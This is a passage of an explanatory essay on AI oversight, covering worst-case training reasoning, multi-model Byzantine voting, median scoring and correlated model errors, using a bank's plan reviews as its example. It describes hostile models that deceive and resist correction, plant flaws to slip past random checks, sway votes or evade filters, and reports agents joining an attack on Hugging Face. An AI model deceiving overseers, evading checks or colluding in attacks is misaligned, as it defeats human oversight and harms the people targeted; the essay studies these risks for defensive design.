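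Christiano applies the cryptographer's reasoning to AI training. He proposes a training method, then looks for any plausible story in which it produces a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes the method or checks whether the story contradicts known facts. He argues that this can be easier than predicting how real models will behave, because it takes little time to think of one failure, and simple imagined cases are enough. If he found no such story, the method would also have a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe.

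Christiano put the chance of finding such a method at 25–50%, and thought that a failed search would probably still identify simple cases where the problem looks unavoidable. He compares his approach to early cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had exact definitions. Cryptographers eventually found definitions that cover attacks nobody has imagined, but Christiano's search ends when people run out of stories about how a method could fail. He expects convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to break the method rather than a proof of safety.

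### The objection that training has no opponent

Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) answers a researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity and wants AI developers to think like security engineers. Pope points out that a defence which blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt, whereas a training method that produces a model with good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because the training process doesn't change to defeat it. He adds that nobody would recommend raising children by treating them as attackers. He accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but says that the possibility of creating one later doesn't make today's training process an adversary. In his view, researchers should therefore try to avoid creating hostile systems, since defending against every level of hostile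 intelligence is probably impossible.

Shlegeris agrees about training, where he thinks rare misaligned models that could survive it matter in proportion to how common they are. But he applies worst-case reasoning to a misaligned model once it exists, because a model that loses only some of its ways to cheat can still use the others.

*Where does adversarial pressure come from* argues that a strong search for plans and an imperfect evaluator are enough to produce bad plans that the evaluator accepts. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* extends this argument to training. If the designers have made a false assumption about the training data, a more capable model is more likely to discover it, so they would be safer with a less capable one. For example, if they delete a dangerous subject from the data, a capable model may be able to work out what is missing from the gap that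 remains.

The tests of planners with world models support the reply about search, but they also support Pope. Six of the 13 combinations were sound, and a trial on about 50 problems can show in advance whether a planner needs repair. Adversarial pressure can therefore arise without an adversary, but it doesn't always, and developers can sometimes measure it.

The objection affects where the bank should spend money more than how it should review a plan. Suppose training produces a hostile planner 1% of the time, and that planner puts one fatal flaw in its first plan. With ten random checks, the chance that the bank approves a fatal plan is 0.9%. Doubling the checks reduces it to 0.8%, while halving the chance of a hostile planner reduces it to 0.45%. But the bank can't confirm that it has halved that chance, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure it, whereas it can count its checks.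 If the planner is hostile, every later plan comes from the same model, and ten random checks miss a single flaw in 90% of those plans.

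## Using several AI systems to check one another

The bank could put the same decision to several AI models and act only if enough of them agree. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes this, treating each model as a possibly Byzantine replica. The design runs 3f + 1 models on the same input to tolerate f faulty ones. The bank would therefore need four models to tolerate one faulty one, and three of the four would have to support an action. In one version, based on PBFT, one model proposes an output and the others validate it.

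They consider protocols like Raft insufficient because a model may produce actively misleading output. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) instead treats model errors as crash faults and uses 2f + 1 agents. A wrong answer is not a crash, since a mistaken model still votes. But 2f + 1 models can be enough if a program that the bank trusts collects the answers, because f + 1 correct answers outvote f wrong ones. The larger number matters when the models have to settle the result among themselves.

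deVadoss and Artzt also discuss five models with f = 1, and leave open whether three or four of them must approve. By the quorum count it has to be four, because two groups of three might have only the faulty model in common.

The proposal assumes that the models receive identical inputs, that their outputs are comparable, that a faulty model cannot tamper with the others, and that no more than f of them fail together. To make the last assumption plausible, deVadoss and Artzt recommend models with different designs and training data, ideally from different vendors.

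Even then, a majority can outvote the one model that is right. In one of their examples, four of a self-driving car's five models recognise an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth mistakes it for a person, and the car drives on. The car would also drive on if the object were a person and only the fifth model recognised it as one. A car that braked whenever any model detected a person would avoid that accident, but a single faulty model could stop it at any time. The bank faces the same choice between safety and liveness, and it should probably let any one model block the deletion of backups.

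### Groups that cannot settle on a number

Ordinary software could run PBFT, with each model supplying only its answer. In two experiments from 2026, the models had to reach agreement themselves.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports experiments with groups of four, eight and 16 agents running Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models. Each agent started with a random whole number up to 50. In every round, it sent all the others a number and a reason, then voted to stop or continue. The run ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The run succeeded if all honest agents held the same number at the end and at least one of them had started with it.

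Without any Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded.

| Runs without Byzantine agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions mention possible Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions do not mention them | 75.4% |
| Groups of four, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number. A single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse, mostly because runs timed out. This happened even though the simulator sent each message to everyone, which prevented the Byzantine agents from equivocating.

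In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. The 3f + 1 bound allows up to seven Byzantine agents alongside them, since 15 + 7 = 3 × 7 + 1, but the groups often failed with two. The theory guarantees only that some algorithm succeeds within the bound, and the models were not following such an algorithm, so these failures do not contradict it.

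Anand and Pappas then added a classical filter. Before an honest agent makes its next proposal, ordinary code removes the B highest and B lowest numbers it received, where B is the number of Byzantine agents. Suppose B = 1 and the agent receives 20, 22 and 24 from honest agents and 49 from a hostile one. The filter removes 20 and 49. If the hostile agent sends 23 instead, its number survives, but any surviving number lies within the range of the honest agents' numbers. Each figure in the table comes from ten runs and shows how often all honest agents ended with the same number. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its words.

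| Temperature | Byzantine agents | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

Ten runs are too few to compare individual rows, but the filter's benefit is clear. Without it, no group with six Byzantine agents reached agreement, whether the limit was 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The bank would not need to know B exactly, because a filter set for six Byzantine agents also worked when there were four, two or none. With none, it raised agreement from 60% to 100%, so part of its benefit comes from helping the honest models agree with one another.

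The filter kept working even with more than seven Byzantine agents, but only because the attack was crude. Nobody had told the hostile agents about the filter, and they pushed towards the ends of the range, where it removes numbers. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker who stays inside the honest range could evade it.

### Agreement on a bad answer

If the group times out, the bank has no plan, which is usually better than having a harmful one. Berdoz and colleagues rarely saw a run stop with an invalid result, and conclude that Byzantine agents mainly prevent agreement. But they had instructed these agents to prevent agreement, as had Anand and Pappas. A hostile planner that wants the bank to adopt its plan would instead help the others agree. Neither experiment could show a group agreeing on a harmful answer, because the agents were choosing a number and no number was better than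 any other.

The two papers also use "invalid consensus" differently. Anand and Pappas use it for runs in which the honest agents ended with different numbers. Berdoz and colleagues use it for any run that the agents voted to stop without meeting the conditions for success, and they count timeouts separately.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested groups of models on true and false claims. Some of the models confidently agreed on false claims, even without an attacker. These models had at most nine billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger models a bank would use.

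### Taking the median of the scores

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system that scores candidate answers so that models don't have to converge on one. Several worker models answer a question independently. Evaluator models then score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency. The system combines the evaluators' scores and returns the highest-scoring answer.

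It combines the evaluators' scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. When each evaluator gives a single score, this is the ordinary median. Suppose five evaluators score two plans out of 100, and the fifth is hostile and tries to make the bad plan win.

| | Honest scores | Hostile score | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan | 70, 74, 76, 80 | 0 | 60 | 74 |
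| Bad plan | 48, 52, 54, 58 | 100 | 62.4 | 54 |

Choosing by mean score selects the bad plan, while choosing by median selects the good one. The good plan's five scores are a total distance of 86 from their median, 74, and 120 from their mean, 60. However extreme the hostile score is, it can only move the good plan's median between 74 and 76.

The method works only if the honest evaluators agree fairly closely. Suppose two of the five evaluators are hostile, and the three honest ones give the good plan 50, 74 and 76 and the bad plan 48, 52 and 60. If the hostile evaluators give the good plan very low scores and the bad plan very high ones, the medians are 50 for the good plan and 60 for the bad one, so the bad plan wins even though most evaluators are honest.

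In a test with eight honest evaluators, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer when there were up to six hostile evaluators. With seven, it chose the hostile worker's answer, even though most evaluators were honest. The hostile workers were easy to spot because their answers contained advertisements and altered numbers.

On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 and 50 for two methods in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. However, Jo and Park assumed that the leader would propose the lowest-ranked answer that could still win the vote, so the comparison favours DecentLLMs.

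A robust rule limits the influence of an unusual score, but it can't correct a mistake that most evaluators make. In one of Jo and Park's examples with eight honest evaluators, a wrong answer came fourth out of ten with a combined score of 83, close to the winner's 88.2. Two honest evaluators gave it full marks, and one correct answer scored only 55.6.

Weighting votes by each model's confidence can make matters worse. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises an earlier scheme for relying on agents' reported confidence, since a hostile agent can claim to be certain. In the paper's own design, the receiving agent judges how much confidence a message deserves.

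### Comparing answers that vary from run to run

PBFT's clients wait for matching answers, which honest replicas produce because they run a deterministic program. Language models often don't give the same answer twice, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the token (a word or word fragment) it scores highest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes a test in which one model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

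The most common text appeared 78 times. At that rate, four honest replicas would produce three identical texts in fewer than 3% of cases, so a quorum based on matching texts would almost never form.

The variation comes from rounding. A computer that kept three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of such additions depends on which other requests the computer processes at the same time. If two words have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

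When Thinking Machines fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds, though Thinking Machines had not put much effort into optimising it.

Checking for identical outputs works only with copies of one model given the same input, and those copies will also make the same mistakes. Models from different vendors may make different mistakes, but they will word the same plan differently. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing outputs to a common set of actions or labels before the vote. For example, one model could write a 100-step plan and three others could answer "approve" or "refuse". Their answers would be easy to compare, but each would be only as good as that model's review of the plan. A vote also gives the models no incentive to search for flaws, as a debate would.

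### Nine models, about two votes

Suppose three models each judge a plan correctly 90% of the time, and the bank follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.9^3+3\times0.9^2\times0.1=0.972$$

so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. If the three always make the same errors, it stays at 10%.

Real models fall in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

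$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as only 2.6 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

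The correct answer in this test was the majority verdict of 100 people. They often disagreed, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when the models chose the better of two responses.

The next table applies this correlation to models that are right 90% of the time. The middle row assumes that all the models share one result in 39.1% of cases and that their errors are independent in the rest.

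| How errors are related | Error of one model | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| Correlation of 0.391 | 10% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, adding more models never brings the error below 3.9%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that such a floor also exists under a different statistical model of correlated errors.

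Buying from several vendors gives limited protection, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The bank would presumably want accurate models, so the ones it chose would be more likely to share errors. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs also shared mistakes.

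Majority voting can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote did not always select its answer.

Giving copies of one model different inputs makes their errors slightly less alike. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three set-ups to classify speakers at council meetings, and they were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% accurate. A majority vote among the three reached 87.7%, one percentage point above the best set-up, but would have reached 94.3% if their errors had been independent. Giving the copies different instructions may not help at all. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) assigned different problem-solving strategies to copies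 of a model in a mathematics competition and concluded that this approach does not work.

The bank can at least choose its voting rule with these correlations in mind. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) does this using votes from 28 models on four tasks, and allows false approvals and false refusals to differ in severity. Suppose the bank requires all three of its models to approve a plan, and each misjudges good and bad plans alike 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, the bank would approve 0.1% of bad plans and refuse 27.1% of good ones. If their errors were identical, both figures would be 10%, the same as with one model. The bank should therefore measure how often its models fail together on plans like its own before it pays to run a second or third model.

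### When the whole group is hostile

Measured error rates are of little use for judging a model that behaves well until it has a reason not to. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of being hostile. With four independently trained models, the chance that two or more are hostile, more than the limit of one, is about 0.06%. With four copies of one model, the chance is 1%, because either all of them are hostile or none are, and adding more copies doesn't change it.

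Agents can also draw one another into attacks. In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were in contact with one another joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A Byzantine protocol among the 1,200 could have withstood at most 399 faulty members. The 1,200 were not a random sample of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.
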